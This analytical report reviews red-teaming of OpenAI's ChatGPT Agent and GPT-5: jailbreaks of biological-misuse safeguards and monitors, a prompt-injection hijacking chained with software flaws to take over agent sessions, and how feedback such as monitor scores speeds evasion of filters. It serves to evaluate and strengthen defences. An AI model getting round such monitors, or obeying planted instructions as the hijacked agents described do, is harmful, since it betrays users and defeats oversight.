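The arrangement is looser for software developers who use GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, the interface that connects a model to other companies' products. OpenAI may hold back a flagged user's output until the monitor has cleared it. Or it may run the monitor while the model is generating a reply and interrupt if something looks dangerous, which suggests that the user could already have seen part of the reply. OpenAI also has trouble telling whether harmful requests come from a developer or one of the developer's customers. It introduced an identifier that lets developers distinguish their users, so that it can block one person without cutting off a whole company. The identifier is optional at first, but OpenAI may withdraw access from developers who decline to use it after repeated harmful requests.

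In the next layer, automated systems and human reviewers with biothreat expertise look through conversations for people trying to create a biological threat. OpenAI can ban these users, try to recognise them if they return under other accounts, and in extreme cases notify the police. OpenAI tested this on two days of traffic from its own red-teamers, and its staff reviewed and banned everyone who had been active. Red-teamers in the middle of a campaign are probably easier to spot than a careful attacker.

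Rapid remediation deals with jailbreaks that surface after release. OpenAI searches for them on social media and in its own traffic, and pays outsiders to report them. A dedicated team may then reproduce the attack, confirm that the automated systems missed it, patch those systems, update the tests and decide whether the model needs retraining. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get ten biological and chemical questions answered from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The first team to get all ten answered using several prompts would receive $10,000. The larger prize for a single prompt is consistent with OpenAI's view that reusable methods are the main danger.

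### What the test scores imply together

OpenAI published separate scores for the model's training and for the two automatic checks. Recall is the share of relevant content that a check catches, and precision is the share of flagged content that is relevant.

| Layer | Test material | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent's training | Hard prompts from red-teamers with biosafety-relevant PhDs | 0.879 of replies safe |
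| ChatGPT Agent's training | Risky prompts that resemble real traffic | 0.969 of replies safe |
| gpt-5-thinking's training | The same hard prompts from red-teamers | 0.921 of replies safe |
| gpt-5-thinking's training | Risky prompts that resemble real traffic | 0.957 of replies safe |
| Topic classifier | Content that represents ordinary traffic | Recall 0.960, precision 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Past failures and borderline cases | Recall 0.838, precision 0.647 |

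Suppose that 1,000 of the red-teamers' hard prompts reach ChatGPT Agent. The model handles 879 of them safely and gives an unsafe reply to 121. The topic classifier recognises about 116 of those replies as biology and passes them on, and the monitor blocks about 97. The other 24 reach the user. Five of them got past the topic classifier and 19 got past the monitor. As a formula, this is

$$(1-0.879)\times(1-0.960\times0.838)\approx0.121\times0.196\approx0.024$$

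So if the layers failed independently, about 2.4% of such prompts would get through. OpenAI used the same classifier and monitor for GPT-5 and did not retest them. With gpt-5-thinking's better score of 0.921, the same calculation gives about 1.5%.

These figures are only illustrative, partly because each score comes from a different set of test material. PhD red-teamers wrote the prompts used to test the model. The topic classifier's test used content typical of ordinary traffic, with machine-made labels for what counted as biology. OpenAI deliberately made the monitor's test hard by including successful jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor would therefore probably catch more than 84% of ordinary dangerous replies, and it may have several chances to catch each one, which suggests that the true figure for these prompts is lower than 2.4%.

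The assumption of independence is more doubtful, and it probably errs in the other direction. A disguise that stops the model from noticing a dangerous request may also work on the monitor, since both are language models. The published scores are compatible with any share of prompts getting through, from none, if the model and the monitor never failed on the same prompt, to 12.1%, if the monitor missed every reply on which the model had failed.

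A percentage like this also describes a fixed list of prompts, and an attacker can write new ones. Someone who understands the system looks for prompts that defeat every layer together, and a universal jailbreak is a method of producing them. An attacker who has one is far more than 2.4% likely to succeed on the next question. Even an attacker who just kept trying prompts of average quality would succeed after about 42 attempts on average. By the same arithmetic, the monitor would have blocked about four replies along the way, and account enforcement relies on this sort of evidence.

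The precision figures show that the monitor also affects legitimate users. On the hard test set, about a third of what it flagged was acceptable biology. OpenAI accepted these false positives in order to catch more dangerous content. It also planned a trusted-access programme to give vetted researchers detailed answers to dual-use questions, though still no help with weaponization.

### Seven universal attacks on the early agent

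UK AISI began testing in May 2025 with o3 and an earlier version of the safeguards. The model was already public, and OpenAI had put a first version of its safeguards on it. According to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*, a news item on that first version, OpenAI's red teams had already spent 1,000 hours identifying unsafe exchanges.

OpenAI supplied a set of biological queries, and UK AISI's testers looked for single strategies that would get past the safeguards. The testers combined red-teaming and biosecurity expertise, and had access to prototypes and internal information that a real attacker would lack. When they found a weakness, OpenAI patched it and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

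Over four rounds of testing, UK AISI found seven universal attacks on o3 that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. This count excludes any attacks that worked only on o3. Because the seven worked on both products, the weaknesses were probably at least partly in the monitoring or the written policy, which the products shared. They could also be in the training, since the agent and o3 are closely related.

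OpenAI reports that it patched all seven. When it published the system card on 17 July, it was still planning to give UK AISI the updated system for further testing, so the only public evidence that the patches worked was OpenAI's own statement. The card does not include details of how any of the attacks worked, how many hours they took or how many of the queries the model answered under each one. UK AISI confirmed the collaboration in a September post but gave no figures either.

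Teran, who praised the safeguards, asked how well the traffic-light system would resist jailbreaking. Early versions resisted poorly against well-informed specialists, who broke them seven times in under three months. The released version's resistance is less certain. AI Lab Watch noted that after OpenAI had fixed what the testers found, it was unclear how hard it would be to find another jailbreak.

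### The GPT-5 jailbreak that passed every layer

OpenAI's next product, gpt-5-thinking, came out three weeks later. UK AISI found multiple "model-level" jailbreaks of it, which overcame the model's own training. These jailbreaks did not reduce the model's abilities, which makes the training's failure more serious. The protection against them came from the monitor. OpenAI writes that the monitor "subsequently" flagged the content, but it is unclear whether it always did so before the user could read the reply.

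One of the jailbreaks evaded every layer of the safeguards, including the monitor. In the system card published on 7 August, the day it released GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that this jailbreak "is being patched". OpenAI therefore knew of at least one attack that worked against the whole system when it released the model, and apparently had not finished fixing it. OpenAI argued that anyone developing the jailbreak outside a test would have triggered numerous flags and eventually lost their account.

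The card does not call this jailbreak universal, so it may have worked on only some of the questions. OpenAI added a section on another subject to the card in April 2026 but left the phrase "is being patched" unchanged. The company has very likely fixed the jailbreak since, because it reported in September that it had strengthened the monitors against a set of UK AISI's attacks, but it has not said publicly that it fixed this jailbreak.

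### What OpenAI repaired

In its September post, OpenAI said the campaign had produced "more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports". These reports cover work that continued until GPT-5's release in August, and they include faults in the surrounding product. The seven attacks were universal attack strategies that worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent by mid-July. The larger figure is therefore not a correction of the smaller one, and the two shouldn't be added together because some of the seven attacks are probably among the reports. OpenAI doesn't explain how the figures overlap.

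OpenAI responded to some of the reports by changing the engineering of its products and to others by correcting how its systems enforced policy. It also trained its classifiers on particular weak points. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems, some by hand and some with automated attacks, and OpenAI used them to improve the monitoring and measure the improvement. Like Anthropic's retraining on variations of known jailbreaks, this prepares the monitors mainly for attacks that someone has already found.

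UK AISI also found gaps in how OpenAI had configured its products, which could let malicious content enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. A more accurate monitor would not fix this. None of the recall figures in the system cards account for such failures, because they measure how well a check works on content that reaches it. OpenAI found the end-to-end testing especially useful and fixed the gaps by changing the product configuration.

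The gaps also qualify OpenAI's claim, in both system cards, that its protections cover 100% of the relevant traffic, but how much depends on where the gaps were. OpenAI built custom configurations for UK AISI to test, and it does not say whether the gaps were in these, in the prototypes or in products the public was using.

OpenAI had acknowledged a milder version of the problem in the ChatGPT Agent card. A user might briefly see forbidden information in a summary of the agent's reasoning or in the record of its actions, even if the system then blocked the final answer. OpenAI thought these fragments were unlikely to be detailed enough to do much harm.

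It was also not very concerned about users who piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless-looking questions over several sessions, citing the quiz experiment in which novices gained little from the agent. Each quiz lasted only an hour, so the experiment is weak evidence about repeated sessions.

### How other testers fared

OpenAI had several other groups attack the same safeguards, and most were less successful than UK AISI. To test ChatGPT Agent, it recruited 16 members of its Red Teaming Network, all with biosafety-relevant PhDs and experience of earlier biosafety exercises. They used a pre-release version with early versions of the monitoring. Each chose a task that represented a step towards a weapon and tried to get the highest score on it.

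They made 179 submissions, 110 of which were conversations they considered unsafe. The other 69 were conversations they considered safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the agent had been too cautious. Sixteen of the 179 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk threshold. OpenAI patched some of those and decided after manual review that others contained permitted content, but did not say how many fell into each group. There were therefore at most 16 real failures, and probably fewer. OpenAI does not describe any of them as a universal jailbreak.

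FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT Agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which bypassed some layers of the safeguards but not all. It concluded that the agent was more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested comparably. It also warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, so an attacker who defeated this monitoring might have little left to overcome. UK AISI's later jailbreaks of GPT-5 fit this warning quite well, since the monitor stopped most of them and the one that got past it also got past all the other safeguards.

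Some press coverage mixed these groups up. VentureBeat reported that 16 PhD researchers were given 40 hours and found seven universal exploits. The 16 researchers belonged to OpenAI's network, but FAR.AI did the 40 hours of testing and UK AISI found the seven exploits. The article later credits UK AISI with the seven. It also says that OpenAI classified the agent as High capability in response to the red-teamers' findings, but OpenAI based the decision on gradual improvements in capability.

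The article also wrongly presents scores for resisting prompt injection as improvements that followed the red-teaming. The scores compare ChatGPT Agent with a version of Operator, an earlier OpenAI product, and do not concern biology. The article omits that the agent did slightly worse than a different version of Operator on two tests of resistance to data theft.

For GPT-5, OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biological fields to look for jailbreaks through the API. About half had substantial experience of attacking OpenAI's models this way, and the rest had backgrounds in computational biology. They worked for a total of about 380 hours over ten days, shared their findings in a chat channel, and reported 46 potential jailbreaks. Most of the reports included some forbidden content, but OpenAI judged that only three contained anything specific enough to be of practical use. It says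 the monitor would have blocked all three.

Participants on a platform run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, made 28,367 attempts on ten bioweapons tasks and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, a rate of 0.98%. OpenAI sorted the reports into six types and examined ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were automatic grading errors. This is a strong result, but 58 is a small sample. A miss rate of up to about 5%, or about 14 of the 277 reports, could easily have gone unnoticed.

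The monitor's success seems to depend on who is attacking it. It would have blocked every harmful reply that Gray Swan's participants obtained and OpenAI checked, and all three useful replies that the API testers obtained. It caught 84% on a test set that included its own past failures, and it missed at least one attack by UK AISI, whose testers could read the monitor's chain of thought. The high rates probably apply to attackers who focused on the model and knew little about the monitor.

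FAR.AI returned for 80 hours over one week, this time attacking GPT-5 through the API. OpenAI reports that FAR.AI found several partial vulnerabilities and a potential attack that bypassed the monitoring but made the answers substantially worse. According to OpenAI, FAR.AI found nothing that evaded every layer and still produced high-quality output. FAR.AI itself writes in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that it "managed to fully bypass all real-time safeguards", and that OpenAI mitigated the vulnerability before deployment.

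The accounts are compatible if both refer to the same attack. FAR.AI's description leaves out the loss of quality, and OpenAI's "every layer" includes account enforcement, which does not operate in real time. The accounts differ more on the repairs, because OpenAI wrote that it was addressing some of FAR.AI's findings and would strengthen the system after deployment. OpenAI may have fixed the most serious vulnerability before launch and left lesser ones for later. Either way, FAR.AI and UK AISI had each found a way around the monitoring by the time GPT-5 came out.

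OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with o3 in two tests. When red-teamers tried to produce harmful conversations with both models, they rated GPT-5 safer 60% of the time (95% confidence interval: 53% to 67%). When they tried to extract as much information as possible on ten bioweapons tasks, they got similar amounts from both models, though often slightly more from o3. Microsoft's red team, which covered biological and other weapons among 18 areas of harm, found GPT-5 highly resistant to generic single-message jailbreaks. Tailored attacks over several messages occasionally worked but took a lot of effort.

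| Testers | Target | Published effort | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert network | ChatGPT Agent before release | 16 people | 179 submissions, 16 over the risk threshold |
| FAR.AI | ChatGPT Agent | 40 hours | 3 partial vulnerabilities |
| UK AISI | o3, then early ChatGPT Agent | Four rounds | 7 universal attacks |
| API testers | GPT-5 | 19 people, about 380 hours | 46 reports, 3 of practical use |
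| Gray Swan participants | GPT-5 | 28,367 attempts | 277 reports of 6 types |
| FAR.AI | GPT-5 | 80 hours | Several partial vulnerabilities and one potential full bypass with poor answers |
| UK AISI | GPT-5 | Not given | Multiple model-level jailbreaks, one of which evaded every layer |

These numbers count different things, so they can't be used to rank the testers. A submission from the expert network could be a set of conversations about one task, and a single universal attack could generate any number of such submissions. Gray Swan's 277 reports come down to six types, close to UK AISI's seven attacks, but the monitor would have stopped every harmful reply in the Gray Swan sample. The groups also attacked different versions, and some tested mainly the model while others tested the whole system.

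Nobody can compare UK AISI's success rate with the API testers' one report in eight hours or Gray Swan's 0.98% either, because its hours and number of failed attempts are missing. OpenAI's totals don't supply these figures. According to CyberScoop, the GPT-5 card listed more than 9,000 hours of red-teaming at launch, but it now lists more than 5,000. The current total covers all the campaigns, including those on violent attacks and prompt injection. In September, OpenAI gave "5000+ hours" as the figure for testing its biological safeguards alone, which is probably too high.

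The testers' skills also differed. OpenAI had observed in June that most expert red-teamers don't know enough biology to judge whether an answer is dangerous, and that most biologists have little experience breaking models, so it paired the two for its most sophisticated tests. UK AISI had both on one team, along with inside information and months of repeated attempts, so one would expect its higher yield even if its testers were no more talented than the others.

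## CAISI's takeover attack on ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, CAISI tested whether an outsider could turn a user's ChatGPT Agent against them. The attacker had to reach the agent through the material it handled while doing the user's work. In UK AISI's test of the same product, the testers played a user who wanted dangerous help. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent the attack CAISI tested, because the user has asked for something innocent. The biological monitor's scores are not relevant either, because CAISI was testing product security.

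### How an outsider hijacks an agent

Agent hijacking means planting instructions in content that an AI agent reads, so that it acts for the attacker instead of its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a mild example, in which a user asks an agent to find an apartment and one listing contains text written to make the agent recommend it regardless of what the user wanted. In a worse case, an attacker uses an email to trick an agent with access to the user's inbox into finding bank statements and sending them to the attacker.

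CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces the problem to how developers build agents. The model generally receives the developer's instructions and the web pages or emails it has to read as a single input, which doesn't clearly separate the instructions it should follow from the text it should only read. Older software has had the same weakness wherever it failed to keep commands separate from data.

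CAISI published that work under its old name in January 2025, six months before the ChatGPT Agent test. It used AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich in which an agent encounters attacks while doing legitimate tasks in simulated settings, such as an office or a bank. The agent ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the most resistant models. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks that the team had set aside for testing. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although they were not designed for them. The upgraded model resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor had, but that was weak evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who had studied it.

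CAISI also added more harmful tasks to the framework. In one, the hijacked agent had to download and run a program from an untrusted address, on a machine that stood in for the user's computer. This attack often worked, and CAISI singled it out as a disproportionate risk because someone who can run a program on a victim's computer can go on to conventional hacking. So CAISI was already treating hijacking as a route to conventional hacking before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent.

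### What the agent could reach and what protected it

ChatGPT Agent works on its own virtual computer, separate from the user's machine. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) lists a visual browser, where the agent clicks and types as a person would, a simpler text browser, and a command-line terminal for running code. Users can also add connectors, which let the agent read from services such as Gmail and GitHub. For other websites, a user can take over the browser, log in and hand control back.

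OpenAI does not collect passwords that users type while they have control. But users may stay logged in afterwards, for as long as each website allows, unless they clear the browsing data. Keeping passwords from the model is therefore only partial protection, because an attacker who controls the agent's computer may find accounts already open. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that the agent's wider set of tools and larger user base made it riskier overall than its predecessor, Operator.

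To defend the agent against hijacking, OpenAI trained the model to ignore planted instructions and added automated monitors and filters that it could update quickly when it learned of a new attack. The agent was supposed to ask for confirmation before consequential steps such as a purchase. On sensitive sites, such as email or banking, a "watch mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI also limited the terminal's network access, mainly to downloading images and certain datasets, and switched off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker couldn't steal data from it.

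OpenAI published these scores for the model's training, with higher numbers meaning better resistance:

| Test | ChatGPT Agent | Operator 4o | Operator o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions or data-theft attempts, text browser | 99.5% | Not given | Not given |
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Resisting theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 75% | 80% |
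| Resisting theft of data the agent would have to fetch, visual browser | 67% | 58% | 75% |

OpenAI describes the text-browser examples as synthetic, so ChatGPT Agent or another model wrote them. The visual-browser tests came from situations that red-teamers had found, which probably explains much of the drop from 99.5%. The data-theft scores are more worrying, because the agent retrieved sensitive information for the attacker in a third of the cases in the last test. The agent scored two points below Operator o3 on the first data-theft test and eight points below it on the second. OpenAI does not give the number of cases, so the two-point gap may be noise, though the eight-point gap is less likely to be.

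These scores cover the model alone, so the complete product should have done better. How much better depends on whether the other layers still work when the model fails. Confirmations rely partly on the model, which OpenAI trained to ask for them. The agent asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate, and in at least 99.9% of the most critical ones, such as financial transactions. But OpenAI reports these figures as a check on the agent's own mistakes, and they may not hold when the agent is following an attacker's instructions. The network limits don't rely on the model's judgement.

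### Two flaws that looked useless

OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped the team understand how the system was built. The team, which had experts in cybersecurity and AI agents, later attacked the released product. In its September post, OpenAI says that CAISI found two new traditional software vulnerabilities. CAISI at first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker, because the product's security measures seemed to make them impossible to exploit.

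CyberScoop attributes this early judgement to OpenAI's engineers, which would mean the company underrated flaws reported by outsiders. OpenAI's post attributes it to CAISI. In OpenAI's account, the specialists who found the flaws underrated them at first but kept working on them.

After further analysis, CAISI found that it could get past the protections by combining the two flaws with an agent hijacking attack. Security researchers call this an exploit chain, because each weakness makes the next one usable. CAISI's working demonstration also got past several of the AI-based protections and succeeded about half the time.

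Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used the chain to remotely control the computer systems that the agent could access in that session. The attacker could also have impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The control applied to one session, and OpenAI does not claim that it extended to the user's own computer.

OpenAI does not say how many attempts the 50% is based on, or which protections failed. If every successful run needed the hijacking step, that step must have worked at least about half the time under CAISI's conditions. In OpenAI's tests, the model had failed in 5% to 33% of the visual-browser cases. The conditions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the January work would lead one to expect a tailored attack to succeed more often than attacks from a fixed test set.

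It is also unclear how much an attacker would gain by trying again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in two attempts 75% of the time, and at least once in five attempts 97% of the time. In January, CAISI tried five hijacking tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every task had an independent 57% chance on each try, the average would have risen to almost 100%, so some attacks must have kept failing for reasons other than bad luck. The same may be true of the July chain, but even then an attacker could target many users instead of trying the same one repeatedly.

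CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities. OpenAI reasonably presents this as an example of AI helping with security testing, but does not say what the agent contributed or how much time it saved. Paying subscribers had the same product, so this particular help was not limited to government testers.

### What OpenAI repaired

CAISI reported the attacks immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI's statement is the only public evidence of the one-day fix, since NIST's short notice gives no technical detail. CAISI attacked the released product, so ordinary users were probably exposed for some time before the fix. OpenAI does not say when it made the fix or whether it looked for signs that anyone else had used the flaws.

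OpenAI very likely closed the two software flaws, blocked the particular hijacking attack, or did both, any of which could break the chain. But it can't have eliminated agent hijacking in a day. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published that December about its browser, OpenAI compares the problem to scams and says it is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". A new software flaw could therefore combine with a new hijacking attack in the same way, and the July repair would not protect against that.

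### Why separate tests would have missed it

A conventional security team would have found the two software flaws, concluded, as CAISI did at first, that nobody could exploit them, and probably given them low priority for repair. A team testing only the model would have found another hijacking attack, a type of failure OpenAI had already disclosed, and might have expected the product's other protections to contain the damage. Both teams would have considered their findings minor, and neither would have reported a takeover.

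The argument is stronger for the software flaws than for the hijacking. A hijacked agent can leak private email without any software flaw, so a careful tester might have rated the hijacking as serious on its own. Security researchers have long chained small bugs together, but this chain was unusual because one link was a language model's tendency to follow instructions it should have ignored. Finding that link takes different skills from finding a software bug. Rating a bug as unexploitable also assumes that the rest of the product behaves as designed, which is a poor assumption for an agent that sometimes follows attackers' instructions.

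TechRadar's *Researchers claim ChatGPT has a whole host of worrying security flaws* reports a similar case, in which the security company Tenable found flaws in ChatGPT that seemed small individually but together formed a complete attack chain, from planted instructions to data theft. Tenable has a commercial interest in such findings. It said OpenAI had fixed some of the flaws but several remained.

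NIST has since made this combination an explicit subject of its work. In January 2026, NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* asked for evidence on the risks of "combining AI model outputs with the functionality of software systems", as distinct from flaws that agents share with other software. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among respondents that established cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

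According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, a NIST workshop with more than 400 participants concluded that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection. A compromised agent can also be connected to many other services, so isolating one machine may not stop it.

### Later tests of hijacking

Most of the testing published since July 2025 measures hijacking alone, not in combination with software flaws. For its Atlas browser, OpenAI trained a language model to invent hijacking attacks. The model tries each attack on a simulated copy of the target agent, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the attack. In one attack it found, an email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI used such attacks to retrain the agent and strengthen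 its other safeguards. This is a promising way to find hijacking attacks before outsiders do, but nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that it also looks for software flaws to combine with them.

CAISI, UK AISI and several developers also worked with Gray Swan on a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In nearly all the scenarios, the attack also had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply, because that is often all a user reads.

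The overall success rate of about 3% is not evidence that agents had become far safer since CAISI measured 81%, because the competition counted every failed experiment along the way, whereas the 81% was for a finished attack. The conditions also favoured the attackers, who could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, although they had only one turn to do it. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind rather than an estimate of how often they happen in practice.

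Some attack strategies worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. Gray Swan has kept repeating the competition, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

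In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen real attackers make significant use of prompt injection, though it expected them to put serious effort into it. The potential damage has grown since then. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that can act across a user's apps and files and work on one project for hours.

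## What the testers' special access changed

When the institutes attacked the misuse safeguards, both companies gave them tools and internal information that a real attacker would lack, and OpenAI also stopped banning UK AISI's accounts. An outsider would therefore probably need longer to find the same jailbreaks, and might be banned first. CAISI had far less help when it took control of ChatGPT Agent, where the only special help OpenAI describes was early access to the product.

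### What each company supplied

Anthropic gave both institutes the same kinds of access. OpenAI's published list describes UK AISI's access. According to OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent, CAISI also received prototypes, but OpenAI mentions the policy text and the monitor's reasoning only in connection with UK AISI.

| What the testers received | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard prototypes | Several early versions of the classifiers, then later ones | Non-public prototypes |
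| Helpful-only models | Yes | Yes |
| Versions with some protections off | A range from no protection to full safeguards | Selected protections switched off |
| Policy text | Detailed content rules, with specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers | Internal guidance on biological misuse |
| Design documents | Safeguard architecture, safeguards reports and known vulnerabilities | Details of the safeguards, including the monitor's design |
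| Feedback during an attack | Live classifier scores | The monitor's chain of thought |
| Account bans | Not mentioned | Suspended |

UK AISI confirms that both companies supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and says its evaluations benefited.

### What each item does for an attacker

Prototypes let the testers start before launch, when the developer could still change the design.

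Testers can compare a jailbroken model with a helpful-only version, which has no safeguards, to see how much of the model's ability survives the jailbreak and so which of two working jailbreaks is worth improving. The comparison doesn't show whether the model's instructions would work in a laboratory, because the helpful-only version makes mistakes too.

Switching off individual protections makes it easier to understand why an attack failed. When an attack on the complete system fails, an outsider often can't tell which layer stopped it. The testers of Anthropic's safeguards could develop an attack against an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger and stronger defences. OpenAI disabled particular protections so that UK AISI could examine the others separately. A tester still has to combine the methods that beat individual protections into one attack that beats them all, which may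 be the hardest part.

The policy text shows the boundary between permitted and forbidden content. OpenAI publishes the broad categories, but a tester with the full text can look for dangerous material the rules don't cover, or for permitted requests very close to forbidden ones. Having the full text also helps the developer sort the results, because a gap in the rules needs a different fix from a classifier that misapplies them. Anthropic says its design documents and list of known vulnerabilities let testers concentrate on promising areas instead of "searching blindly".

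Live feedback probably helped most with attacks that need many revisions. As an invented example, suppose a reader is trying to make the publisher's chatbot reveal the murderer, which it must not do. The reader can vary a request in four ways, each with ten settings, and only one of the 10,000 combinations gets past the filter. If the filter reports only "blocked" or "allowed", each failure rules out only one combination, and the search takes about 5,000 attempts on average.

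Now suppose the filter also shows a suspicion score, which starts at 4 and falls by 1 for each dial in the right position. The reader can turn one dial at a time and keep any change that lowers the score. This takes at most 37 attempts, counting the first attempt and up to nine changes on each of the four dials.

Real classifiers are much more complicated than this. Changes to a prompt interact, and a score might hardly move until an attack was nearly right, in which case seeing the score would help very little. But a tester who sees scores can often tell a near miss from a hopeless idea, which isn't possible from a plain refusal.

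The testers of OpenAI's safeguards saw the monitor's chain of thought, which can be more useful than a score. Testers can use a score to judge whether an attack is getting closer to working, but the written reasoning may also show what the monitor detected and which rule it applied. Ordinary ChatGPT users see neither the score nor the reasoning.

With bans suspended, UK AISI's testers could fail as often as their time allowed without losing an account or having to hide their purpose. Suspending bans is the only item on the list that gives the attacker no information, but OpenAI's defence of its safeguards depends heavily on bans.

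### Test, repair, retest

OpenAI met with UK AISI roughly weekly, and its technical teams worked directly with the testers on particular problems. Between rounds of attacks and fixes, OpenAI built special test configurations based on UK AISI's findings so that later rounds could focus on known weak points.

Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with the institutes during what it calls critical phases, and held frequent technical sessions with them. It doesn't say how long those phases lasted or how many rounds of testing there were.

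Both companies say that ongoing work of this kind yields more than a single evaluation. That is plausible, because the testers carried what they learned from one round into the next. Working continuously also increased their advantage over outsiders, who would have had to work out each change to the defences themselves. Anthropic adds that the institutes questioned its assumptions about what evidence it needed, how it monitored its models after release and how quickly it could respond. They could hardly have done that without reading its internal documents.

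Frequent exchanges with testers may leave a developer with safeguards that fit those testers' habits too well. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at UK AISI, set out how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk low. To avoid this overfitting, the developer in their example trains on the testers' attacks only through the same patching process that it uses after release. OpenAI's monitors face this risk because the company used the same set of UK AISI's jailbreaks to improve them and to measure the improvement.

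### The argument from flags and bans

OpenAI thinks real attackers would do worse mainly because they would lose their accounts. It made this argument in the GPT-5 card about the jailbreak that passed every layer, and in September extended it to universal attacks in general. OpenAI says that by the end of the testing, developing an attack that evaded the whole moderation system set off many flags, which would eventually lead to a ban.

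This argument is strong when the attacker is one person using one account. The monitor can detect the failed versions of a jailbreak, though it may miss the finished one. OpenAI's threat model also assumes that an attacker must return repeatedly over weeks or months, which gives reviewers time to notice. NTI's *Risky Business* accepts this reasoning and considers detection and intervention feasible with proper safeguards.

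Results from testers with less access also support it. Participants on Gray Swan's platform who tried to jailbreak GPT-5 were blocked once every four messages on average, and they made about 102 attempts for every high-quality report. Even if each attempt was only one message, that is about 25 blocks per report. FAR.AI found one general-purpose technique that got past some of GPT-5's safeguard layers, but OpenAI expected its use to trigger enforcement as well. The two-day trial in which OpenAI banned all its active red-teamers provides further support.

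UK AISI's special access helps OpenAI's case here. Its testers set off many flags even though they could read the monitor's reasoning. An equally skilled outsider would probably set off more, because they would have to guess why each attempt had failed.

But the ban is a prediction, because OpenAI had switched bans off. OpenAI has not published how many flags UK AISI's attacks produced, how many flags lead to a ban or how long a ban takes. So "eventually" could mean the same afternoon or several weeks later, and a late ban does little good if the attacker already has the answers.

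Clymer and colleagues say a developer might still suspend bans because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks and produce more erratic results. They propose that the developer tell testers when they would have lost an account and add a penalty to their recorded time. To set the penalty, a second team tries to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust for illegal methods that this team can't use. OpenAI does not say that it gave UK AISI's testers such notices or added penalties to their times.

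Their model turns the penalty into an estimate of protection:

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\big(r/Q+E(r)\big)=p_{\text{unguarded}}(r/Q)$$

Each $p$ is the attacker's chance of success after a given amount of time. The attacker wants $r$ answers and could get $Q$ a day from a model without safeguards. $E(r)$ is the total time the attacker spends evading the safeguards to get those answers. With safeguards, the attacker therefore needs longer to reach the same chance of success, and some attackers will give up.

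Bans delay an attacker much more when new accounts are hard to get. Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers at two a day, which would take 30 days without safeguards, and developing a jailbreak takes 20 days and gets ten accounts banned. If replacing an account takes one day, $E(r)$ is 30 days and the whole project takes 60. If strict identity checks make each replacement take ten days, $E(r)$ is 120 days and the project takes 150, with the same number of bans.

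### Many accounts

AI Lab Watch made this objection soon after ChatGPT Agent came out. It did not think bans would work, because it expected banned users to open other accounts. Its reviewer was not especially worried about this kind of misuse compared with other dangers from AI, and so was unlikely to exaggerate the risk.

OpenAI had anticipated the problem in its threat model for ChatGPT Agent, which lists people who use several accounts, take over other people's accounts or return after a ban. OpenAI doesn't describe how it tries to recognise such users. It may also require payment or identity details from developers who want GPT-5 through the API. That is weaker than Clymer and colleagues' example, where every user goes through an identity check.

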